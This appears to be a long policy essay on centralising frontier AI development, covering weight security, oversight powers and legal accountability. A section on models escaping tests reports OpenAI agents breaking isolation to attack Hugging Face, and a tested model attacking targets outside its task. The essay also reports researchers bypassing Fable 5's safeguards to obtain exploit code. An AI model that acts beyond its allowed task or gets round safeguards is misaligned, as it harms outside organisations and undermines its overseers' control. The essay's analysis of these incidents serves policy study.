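Another objection to having several projects is that, even if they do not race, each one is another chance for something to go badly wrong. If each of five projects had an independent 5% chance of producing a dangerous AI, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one of them did. A single project would also be easier to stop, because fewer people would have to agree, and it could investigate a warning sign without worrying that a domestic rival would overtake it.

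The reply was that each project is also another attempt to make AI safe. One careful company could find a method that others copy, or produce convincing evidence that the usual methods are dangerous. A dangerous AI might also do less harm if other developers had safe systems of similar power. This reply is persuasive while AI systems are weak enough for people to correct their mistakes, but much less so if a single failure could be irreversible.

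Davidson and Hadshar tentatively think centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. In a later exchange in the comments, their side had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, two AI companies paused some of their own work. This does not fit very well with the view, often held by supporters of state control, that governments would be more cautious than companies. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in August in some of the training that prepares its models for release. It held back its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training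 environments for several weeks.

OpenAI went further in September, saying it would pause other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Within days, President Trump promised that the United States would not slow AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

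A government is therefore not always more cautious than a company. But the pauses do not show that companies are cautious by nature. Both companies stopped after their own models had broken into other organisations' systems, when continuing could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits. They stopped only some of their work, and the August pauses were short.

Trump was also talking about limits on private companies, which is different from deciding what a state laboratory should do after its own accident. His administration had already restricted access to Fable 5, which Anthropic thought was unjustified. The Atomic Energy Commission is a closer precedent for a state developer in a race. It hid bad test results while under pressure to license reactors faster.

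The race model suggests that voluntary pauses will be least reliable when they are needed most. A leader who is far ahead loses little by waiting a few weeks, but one with a close rival may lose the lead. This applies to a national project racing China as much as to a company.

### Five levels of security

A lead in AI development is worth little if a rival can steal the model weights. RAND, an American research institute, identified 38 ways a developer's weights could be stolen and defined five levels of security (SL1 to SL5) in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024).

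| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professional hackers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies, which can each run over 100 a year |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the top security level as equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion.

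Their draft standard would keep the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Each copy of the weights would stay inside a single building, on machines that run only approved code. The standard would forbid anyone from entering the protected areas alone and require two people to approve critical operations. Hardware would also limit how fast data could leave. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so this limit can work even if other defences fail. At a hypothetical limit of 10 gigabytes a day, a two-terabyte model would take 200 days to copy.

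The same limit makes ordinary work harder. A developer that trains a model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible. A sealed model also cannot serve customers over the internet. The standard is mainly for a company that uses its best models internally to automate AI research, so the company would have to sell access to other models whose theft would matter less.

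Developers still have much to do to prevent theft. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops. The draft standard aims for companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Secure buildings and specialised chips take years to prepare, so a company that waited for an emergency before starting would be too late.

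### What a state can add

Much of this security is ordinary engineering that a company can buy, but vetting staff is harder. Thiergart and colleagues propose five levels of vetting, which they consider the closest private employers can get to government security clearances. They leave open whether this would be enough against a foreign intelligence service, or whether companies would need classified contracts or new laws.

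States also have secret information about who is planning an attack, and they can threaten to retaliate. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts from industry, government and civil society ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority. RAND's list of possible attacks includes armed break-ins and military takeovers, which no company could be expected to repel.

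The state also has a reason to help pay for security, since much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on people outside the company. Gekker and colleagues therefore want public investment in measures that companies cannot justify commercially. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and they disclose that the firm could profit from their recommendations. This is a reason for caution about the priority they give to testing and auditing, but the economic argument for public money does not depend on their judgement.

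None of these measures requires public ownership. The United States already gives security clearances to employees of private defence contractors, and it can share intelligence with a company or subsidise its data centre. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach the top level. Davidson and Hadshar estimated, in the discussion of their note, that the US government could provide SL4, and maybe SL5, for two to five projects.

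Government ownership would make it easier to impose these security measures. A company can refuse a government's help because it fears losing researchers, foreign staff or time, while an official in charge of a state laboratory could order the changes. The government could also legally require companies to adopt the measures, but inspectors would have to check that they complied.

### One target or several

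A single project gives thieves fewer targets. A commenter on Davidson and Hadshar's note used invented numbers to show why the weakest company matters so much. If thieves had a 50% chance of stealing a model from one project, and a 33% chance at each of three separate companies, they would have a 70% chance of succeeding at one or more of the three. Three companies would be as secure as the single project only if the chance at each fell to about 21%.

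The calculation assumes that thieves would try equally hard to steal from the single project. Davidson and Hadshar think thieves would try harder and start earlier, because the merger would convince China that AI was decisive. The project might also be larger than the companies it replaced. A national project with 1,000 employees would give spies more than three times as many potential recruits as three companies with 100 employees each.

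During the Manhattan Project, the United States concentrated its best physicists at guarded sites, yet Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy. Security probably kept the design from less capable countries, but not from the rival with the strongest motive to obtain it. Davidson and Hadshar expect a similar result for AI, with centralisation more likely to keep models from terrorists and small states than from China.

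Other countries might choose sabotage instead. Barnett and Scher describe a scenario in which states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to damage them. This would require security good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see what was happening inside. If a single project were protected to SL5, rivals could not see inside, and one might attack early because it feared losing the chance.

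Better security could also affect the pace of the race. If a rival can steal the winner's weights, coming first gives only a brief advantage. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* suggests that secure weights make winning more valuable and might encourage states to race harder. The paper presents this as one possible effect and does not argue that developers should leave their weights unprotected. Davidson and Hadshar think the opposite effect is more likely, because a country that trusts its security feels less need to hurry.

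Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the methods used to make them. A later RAND report explains that these methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories, which makes them much harder to contain than weights. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with taking more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology. A hostile nationalisation could make this problem worse if experienced researchers left for companies abroad.

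### Breaches at agencies and companies

The state's record gives reason to doubt that it has a security advantage over companies. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. Many of the forms listed debts, drug use and foreign relatives, which helps spies find people to pressure. The office's inspector general had warned about its weak security for years. A government that vetted AI researchers would have to store similar records.

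In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the National Security Agency, which does much of America's electronic spying. In May 2017 other hackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The case is unusually close to the theft of an AI model, because the thieves obtained a working tool that anyone could copy and use. Microsoft had corrected the flaw the tool exploited before WannaCry spread, but a stolen model might find new flaws faster than companies could correct them.

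RAND lists intelligence agencies alongside Google and Microsoft as organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered serious breaches. The hackers who entered Google's systems in 2009 could have altered its source code. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email, and a federal review concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the breach.

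AI companies have already lost control of models through leaks that did not require the skills of a foreign intelligence service. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first Llama model, and someone published the weights online about a week later. The French company Mistral confirmed a leak of one of its models in early 2024.

We cannot tell from these incidents whether agencies or companies are safer, since nobody knows how many attacks each has stopped. National security experts told RAND that the public never hears about most of the advanced attacks by states. Agencies can also classify their failures, while companies often have to report theirs to regulators or customers.

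### Models that get out of their tests

A developer also has to stop a model from attacking others or copying itself out of the developer's systems. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to escape or sabotage research as a kind of disloyal insider. Their first draft contains no defences designed specifically for this problem, though many defences against spies would also help.

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were in a test that was supposed to be isolated from the outside world. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test was scored. The Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached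 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes similar failures at Anthropic, which had set up some of its tests incorrectly.

Limits on a model's task have failed under a public operator as well as under private ones. The Next Web reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some of its safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of the runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to. The institute had simulated all the targets, so the attacks reached no real organisation. Companies can use simulated targets too, but a simulation protects outsiders only if the model cannot reach the real internet from inside it.

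## Who can stop an unsafe system: outside oversight of companies and of governments

A developer may fail to notice that its model is dangerous, or may notice and continue anyway. Someone outside the organization then needs the power to inspect the model, delay it or take it off the market. By late 2026 several authorities in Europe and the United States had some of this power over companies, but very little of it would apply to a laboratory run by the US government.

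### Powers over companies in late 2026

The European Commission has the strongest formal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its AI Office can demand documents, test a model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. About $1 billion would be 3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. But companies do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model, so the Commission will usually have to act after the launch.

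American states rely more on disclosure. Under a California law in force since January 2026, the largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a sum Anthropic earned about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of the year. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors but need not commission an audit. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires similar disclosures.

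At the federal level, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary process for giving the government early access to some AI models. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they can choose together with officials. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed order covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone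 make a biological weapon would not by itself qualify a model.

AI companies made two further commitments in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with Trump. The accord, described in the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

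| Source of power | Inspect | Delay or withdraw | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents and the model itself | Can require withdrawal from the EU market | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue |
| California's law | Published plans and incident reports | No approval needed before release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| June 2026 executive order | Up to 30 days' access, if the developer agrees | By agreement only | None |
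| US export controls | No general right to test models | Can bar foreign users at once | Civil and criminal penalties |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever the company allows | None | None |
| White House accord | An external auditor | None | None |

Export controls are meant to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreign adversaries, but in June 2026 they became the only one of these powers to take a leading model off the market.

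### Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had tested Fable 5's safeguards with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups.

Researchers at Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models and has invested heavily in the company, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. According to The Wall Street Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had also raised concerns with the White House.

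On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals, wherever they were, from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American citizens, whom the letter had not barred.

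The letter was an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Lawfare explained that such a notice takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would normally require. The department often uses these letters to stop sales to particular foreign customers, but Just Security called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

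The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted access for people from every country. Using a model over the internet also may not be an export. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends Claude a question receives an answer, not the model's weights, and Commerce had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

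Commerce could reply that foreign users might ask a model enough questions to train a copy of it, a technique called distillation. According to the same Harvard Law Review essay, this argument is unconvincing because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release of technology, even though a skilled engineer might reconstruct its source code. A legal technology company sued the government on 23 June. Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated rather than waiting for a court to settle these questions.

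Anthropic's own tests suggested that the danger was small. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. The government has not published that evaluation, so outsiders cannot compare it with Anthropic's tests.

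The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also rejected more harmless programming requests than before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Trump's order four weeks earlier had disclaimed any power to require such approval.

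This episode is good evidence that the US government can withdraw a private company's model very quickly. It is much weaker evidence that the government itself is accountable, because it did serious harm to Anthropic and its customers without publicly explaining why. Anthropic did not object to the government having this power, but it wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process and technical standards. It has also started drafting a scale with other companies for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. To score high, a method would have to, among other things, give attackers abilities they could not get from existing tools.

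Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work beside government testers, and a large amount of computing power. These will help officials understand what they are testing, but they also make the testers partly dependent on the company they test, as the FAA was on Boeing's employees.

### GPT-5.6

During the dispute over Fable 5, two White House offices asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI announced on 26 June that it would begin with a small group of partners. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes how the company sent officials the names of customers and received feedback on them. The government approved about 20 organisations for the preview, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

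OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, though it may have had little choice, and said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites unnamed sources who said Lutnick phoned Altman to warn him against a public release without approval. OpenAI had also just seen its main rival lose its two best models overnight.

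Kessler made the threat fairly explicit in July, when a member of the House committee asked how the government could get the next company to come forward voluntarily. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the route in the June order (S&P Global, 2026). The order itself sets no penalty, but the export powers behind it carry penalties.

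GPT-5.6 reached the public on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began. DW reported that the White House had cleared it after technical tests and talks with the company. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" and that the government's technical abilities were impressive. Outsiders cannot tell whether the delay made the model safer without knowing what those changes were.

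The critics whom Roytburg and Nolan quote are more worried about the lack of published criteria or any right of appeal than about a two-week delay, which would be worthwhile if it prevented a serious attack. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described the result as an informal licensing regime with no firm limits on the state's power. Under such a system, a delayed company might be unable to prove whether officials had acted because its model was dangerous or because its chief executive had annoyed the president.

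### Which of these powers would bind a federal laboratory

If the US government trained a frontier model at a national laboratory in California, the EU's AI Act would apply to it only if the government offered the model in Europe. The Act counts public authorities as providers, so a European ministry that put a general-purpose model on the market would have to comply. But the Act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, including defence contractors. Government ownership therefore doesn't itself exempt a system, but a national project would be more likely than a commercial company to have a purely military purpose.

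California would have even less influence. Its strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and a laboratory that Congress funds might have no revenue. Even if California changed the threshold, the US Constitution would prevent it from regulating the federal government without the consent of Congress.

The courts have applied this principle to several of the facilities discussed earlier. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not require air-pollution permits from federal installations, including plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority. The following year Congress required federal facilities to obtain such permits, but let the president grant exemptions. In 2022 the Court struck down a Washington State law that made it easier for sick workers at Hanford to claim compensation from a federal contractor, because the law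 singled out the federal government and its contractors.

The remaining American powers belong to the executive branch, which would also own a state laboratory. The director of the National Security Agency could test the model, but he and the laboratory's leaders would both answer to the president. The Commerce Department could hardly use an export order against another department whose plans the president supported. The White House accord places only a moral obligation on the companies that signed it, and it binds no one else. The president could let outside evaluators into the laboratory but could also remove them.

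### Inspectors general, auditors and committees

American federal agencies have watchdogs that most companies lack. Each large agency has an inspector general, an internal investigator who can examine its records, issue subpoenas and receive complaints from staff. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public can read the parts that do not endanger national security. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, audits how agencies spend public money.

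Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, thinks these bodies would be a useful foundation but would probably lack the technical knowledge to judge a frontier project's safety. They also cannot order an agency to stop anything. An inspector general who discovered an unsafe training run could report it and recommend a halt, but would depend on the agency's leaders or Congress to act.

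The executive can obstruct them as well. The Secretary of Defense may cite national security to block the department's inspector general from investigating intelligence or other sensitive matters, but must explain the decision to Congress. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The head of the Government Accountability Office is safer, with a 15-year term that a president cannot cut short.

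Congressional committees can call witnesses, demand documents and withhold funding. At the House hearing in July, questioning alone got Kessler to admit that the order against Fable 5 had not gone through a review by other departments, though he said it had not needed one. He declined to confirm or deny the report about Jassy. The admission was useful, but it came more than two weeks after the government had lifted the controls.

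The hearing was about the bureau's budget, which gave the committee stronger leverage if it needed it. The bureau wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. A committee could use the same leverage over an AI laboratory's much larger budget. But it would first have to know what the laboratory was doing, and the Atomic Energy Commission kept failed tests secret from the committee that supervised it.

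### Do public bodies obey regulators?

Congress could give a regulator power over both public and private AI laboratories, but the two might not comply equally well. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) studied this question in American environmental law in *When Governments Regulate Governments*. Public bodies own many American power plants, hospitals and water utilities, and private firms own many others. Both kinds do much the same work under the same rules, so researchers can compare them directly.

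Public power plants and hospitals were on average 9% more likely than private ones to violate the Clean Air Act, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). If 100 of every 1,000 private facilities broke the rules, about 109 of every 1,000 public ones would. Public water utilities also violated the Safe Drinking Water Act more often than private ones. Under both laws, regulators were less likely to punish public violators severely. The study covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013.

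Konisky and Teodoro explain this by comparing the expense of obeying the rules with the risk of breaking them. New equipment costs public and private operators the same, but a private firm can usually pass the expense on to its customers, while a public manager has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. Breaking the rules is also less risky for the public manager, because the agency will rarely close, has fewer customers or investors to lose, and may have allies who can get it an exemption.

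In effect, they argue that an operator obeys if d + m < pf + r, where d is the direct cost of obeying, m is the trouble of finding the money, p is the chance of receiving a penalty that survives an appeal, f is the size of the penalty and r is the loss of business and reputation. The numbers below are invented.

| Operator | d | m | p | f | r | Cost of obeying | Expected cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
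| Private firm | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Public agency | 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 20 | 1 | 14 | 6 |

Only the firm obeys, although both face the same rule and fine. Doubling the fine would raise the agency's expected cost to only 11, still below 14. A regulator could triple it, but fining a public body takes money from the public that the regulator is supposed to protect.

Regulators may also be reluctant to punish a government agency. Doing so takes more effort if the agency is likely to win its appeal. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, fought environmental laws that stood in the way of its Tellico Dam. It lost before regulators and judges, but then obtained an exemption from Congress. Officials may also sympathise with fellow public servants or depend on the agency's services. Konisky and Teodoro add that the Environmental Protection Agency could not credibly threaten to shut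 down the US Navy.

Some of the difference in compliance may have other causes. Public operators are often the providers of last resort, so they may run the plants and pipes that no company wants. In an earlier study of drinking water, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec concluded that ownership made little difference when other conditions were equal. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's detailed results show several differences by ownership and broadly agree with their own.

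Older figures look worse for governments but are harder to interpret. Davies and Probst found in *Regulating Government* that public bodies accounted for two-thirds of the major facilities in significant violation of the Clean Water Act. But most large American sewage works are public, so public bodies would have a large share of the violations even if they were as careful as private firms.

Lack of money might be less of a problem for a national AI project than for a town's water utility, since a president who wanted the project would probably fund it generously. The problem with penalties would be larger, because a federal AI regulator would have to punish a favourite project of its own government, whereas a city that owns a power plant can still face a state or federal regulator with no stake in it. Leading AI companies have political allies and expensive lawyers, so they might behave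 more like public agencies than the private firms in the study did.

### Seven safety features for a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how a centralised American project could limit its own risks, without taking a position on whether the government should start one. She proposes seven features, which depend on one another to varying degrees. The judgements in the last column assume that the president wants to go ahead against advice.

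| Feature | Main proposal | Could it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Compulsory reports on dangerous capabilities, an emergency channel and protection for dissenters | Partly, if reports also go to Congress |
| Pause protocols | Any technical employee can halt a training run, and longer pauses need senior approval | For hours or days |
| Board oversight | Technical experts with legal power to refuse training or internal use | Only with secure terms and support from the courts |
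| Audit and risk monitoring | A special inspector general, and a separate team that estimates the risk | The reports might, the staff probably not |
| Geopolitics division | Tracking rivals' progress and planning for crises | Yes, but its advice could become slanted |
| Verification project | Technology to check compliance with future treaties | Perhaps, with outside partners and secure funding |
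| Automated research plan | Limits on how much AI research the project leaves to AI | No, unless the board enforces it |

The pause procedure is inspired by Toyota, where assembly workers can stop the production line if they see a fault. An employee who suspected that a model was escaping control could ask a designated colleague to stop the training run at once. A justification might be due within an hour, and a credible concern would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours. To restart the run, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

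This procedure would work well against carelessness. A president could also order a halt, which would be useful if the danger is diplomatic and the engineers do not know about it. But the procedure offers less protection against a leader determined to continue, because he could replace the employees who kept stopping the run. Hastings-Woodhouse gives the board the final decision on restarting, so the plan's protection against such a leader depends mostly on the board.

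The board would vote before a model was trained, after the first stage of training, before internal use and whenever the project wanted to give the model more access. Each step would need a supermajority. Congress would establish these powers by law, which would make the board stronger than its closest precedent in the nuclear weapons programme, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. That board is entitled to enter the Energy Department's sites and receive an answer to its recommendations, but the department can reject them.

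A law protects the board's powers better than it protects its members from dismissal. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing members with the Senate's approval, as is done for the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before the member's term ended. The Supreme Court had recently let Trump remove members of two other independent boards while their cases continued. A dismissed expert might eventually win in court, but the model could have finished training long before then.

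Information would be harder for a president to take back. If the law required the risk team's estimates and staff dissents to go directly to both parties' leaders on the relevant committees, those leaders would still have them even if the president dismissed the staff who wrote them. Existing whistleblower protection has gaps. Contractors are protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but it is hard to show that an AI danger is specific when experts disagree about whether it exists. Hastings-Woodhouse favours a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

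Some of the features also need science that does not exist yet. She accepts that nobody can write a complete safety case for a model much more capable than today's, and concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause. A president who had promised to beat China would then be under great pressure to lower the standard of proof. The president could do this while keeping every feature, by appointing board members who found weaker evidence convincing.

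Congress could make this harder by letting the project spend money on a large training run only if a recorded supermajority of the board consents. Federal law already forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not provided. Officials are almost never prosecuted for breaking that law, but contractors and chip suppliers might hesitate if they doubted that the government could lawfully pay them. Congress could later remove the condition, and it sometimes sides with the project, as it did with Tellico Dam.

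## Who answers for harm: courts, records and elections

When boards and regulators fail to stop an unsafe system, its provider has little to fear unless someone outside the organisation learns of the harm, demands an explanation and can impose a consequence, such as damages, dismissal or defeat at an election.

Suppose a US federal agency uses an AI service to check who still qualifies for a disability benefit of $900 a month. After an update, the model misreads a common medical code, and 10,000 people who qualify lose their payments. The agency takes three months to fix the fault, so it owes them $27 million. By then, some have fallen behind on rent or gone without medicine.

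### If a company runs the service

The 10,000 people would know at once that their money had stopped, but each would see only their own case. The pattern would be in the company's logs. Freedom-of-information laws seldom cover private companies, and a company can refuse to publish its code or test results because they are trade secrets. An employee might reveal the fault. California's new AI law protects developers' staff who report catastrophic risks, but a $27 million error would not count, because the law defines these as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

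A lawsuit can get the logs disclosed, because each side has to give the other relevant documents. But the claimants first need a case that a court will hear. For negligence, they have to prove that the company owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused their loss. American courts seldom let people recover purely financial losses for negligence if, like these claimants, they have no contract with the company. Someone who fell ill without medicine would have a stronger claim than someone who only missed three payments.

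Product liability can make a producer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. It mainly covers injuries and damaged property, though, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. A new EU directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, but it does not cover purely financial losses either. The agency could sue the company for breach of contract, but software contracts often cap what the supplier must pay.

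The agency could also change supplier, but the people on benefits could not. Competition would therefore protect them only if the agency cared enough about their losses to switch.

Shareholders can sue directors who ignored a known danger. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's shareholders won a $237.5 million settlement in 2021. The directors' insurers paid it, and the money went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families. Shareholders also have little reason to act when harm to outsiders hardly affects the share price, and $27 million would hardly affect Anthropic's share price.

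### If the agency runs the service

The US Constitution requires the government to follow a fair procedure before it takes someone's property, and courts treat benefits a person is legally entitled to as property. The agency normally has to give notice and a chance to reply before it stops disability payments, and a full hearing afterwards. The 10,000 people could therefore appeal and recover the payments they missed. They would have the same right if a company ran the service, because the agency would still be responsible for the benefit.

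This duty can override a government's claim to secrecy. Idaho used a formula to cut the care budgets of disabled adults and claimed the formula was a trade secret. A federal court made the state disclose it and ruled in 2016 that the state had not treated people fairly.

Compensation for an eviction or an illness is much harder to get. In *Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988), people sought damages from the officials responsible after the government wrongly stopped their disability benefits. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because Congress had already provided appeals and back payments.

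Governments also have sovereign immunity, so nobody can sue them without their consent. The United States gave limited consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. It lets people sue over the negligence of federal employees, but without a jury or punitive damages. It excludes claims about a "discretionary function", even if an official abused that discretion. Cass (1987) points out that the text does little to show how far this exception extends, so the courts have had to decide.

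Courts at first read the US government's immunity for discretionary decisions broadly. In 1947, fertilizer that the government had commissioned and controlled exploded at Texas City and killed more than 500 people. The US Supreme Court rejected the victims' claims in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), although Congress later paid them almost $17 million. In the *Varig* case of 1984, the Court also protected the Federal Aviation Administration, which had approved a cabin heater that violated the agency's rules. A plane with such a heater had crashed, but the Court held that the agency could choose how thoroughly to check manufacturers' work. A federal AI regulator that tested only some models could expect similar protection.

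The exception does not cover officials who break a specific rule they have to follow, because such a rule leaves them no discretion. In *Berkovitz by Berkovitz* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously let a case proceed on this ground. Kevan Berkovitz, an infant, had caught severe polio from an oral vaccine, and his family said that officials had licensed it without the test data that their rules required.

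The agency's decision to test the update for two weeks instead of two months would therefore probably be immune. If a binding rule required an employee to review every cut-off and nobody did, the claimants would have a better chance, unless the benefits law itself ruled out their suit. An agency can thus reduce the risk of being sued successfully by writing fewer binding rules for itself, which is a bad incentive when it runs a dangerous system.

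Anyone can ask a federal agency for its records. The agency should normally answer within 20 working days but often takes much longer, and it can withhold trade secrets and classified material. Classification would matter little for an AI system that handles benefits but a lot for a military one. After an Air Force bomber crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians aboard sued the government under the new Federal Tort Claims Act. The government withheld the accident report, saying it contained military secrets, and the Supreme Court accepted that claim in 1953 without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained little that seemed secret.

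Voters can remove the people in charge of an agency, but more than 150 million Americans vote in a presidential election, and they judge the government's whole record. Ten thousand angry people are unlikely to decide the result. They may do better by complaining to their members of Congress, whose offices regularly help constituents with missing benefits and could notice a pattern in the complaints before the agency did.

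### When the company followed orders

A company that builds what the government orders may share some of the government's protection from lawsuits. David Boyle, a Marine helicopter pilot, drowned after a crash because he could not open an escape hatch that swung outward against the water. A jury awarded his family $725,000 from the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988), the US Supreme Court reasoned that suing a contractor over a design the government had chosen could threaten the government's discretion.

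The US Supreme Court allows the government contractor defence only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any danger that only the supplier knew about. The warning requirement discourages concealment, but a supplier that tests very little will know of few dangers to report.

*Boyle* concerned military equipment, and courts disagree about how far it applies elsewhere. An older rule, from the 1940 case *Yearsley*, protects contractors whose actions the government authorised and directed. The table shows how both rules would apply to the 10,000 lost benefits.

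| Cause of the error | The company | The federal government |
|---|---|---|
| The agency ordered cut-offs without human review | Probably protected | Probably immune, since this was a policy choice |
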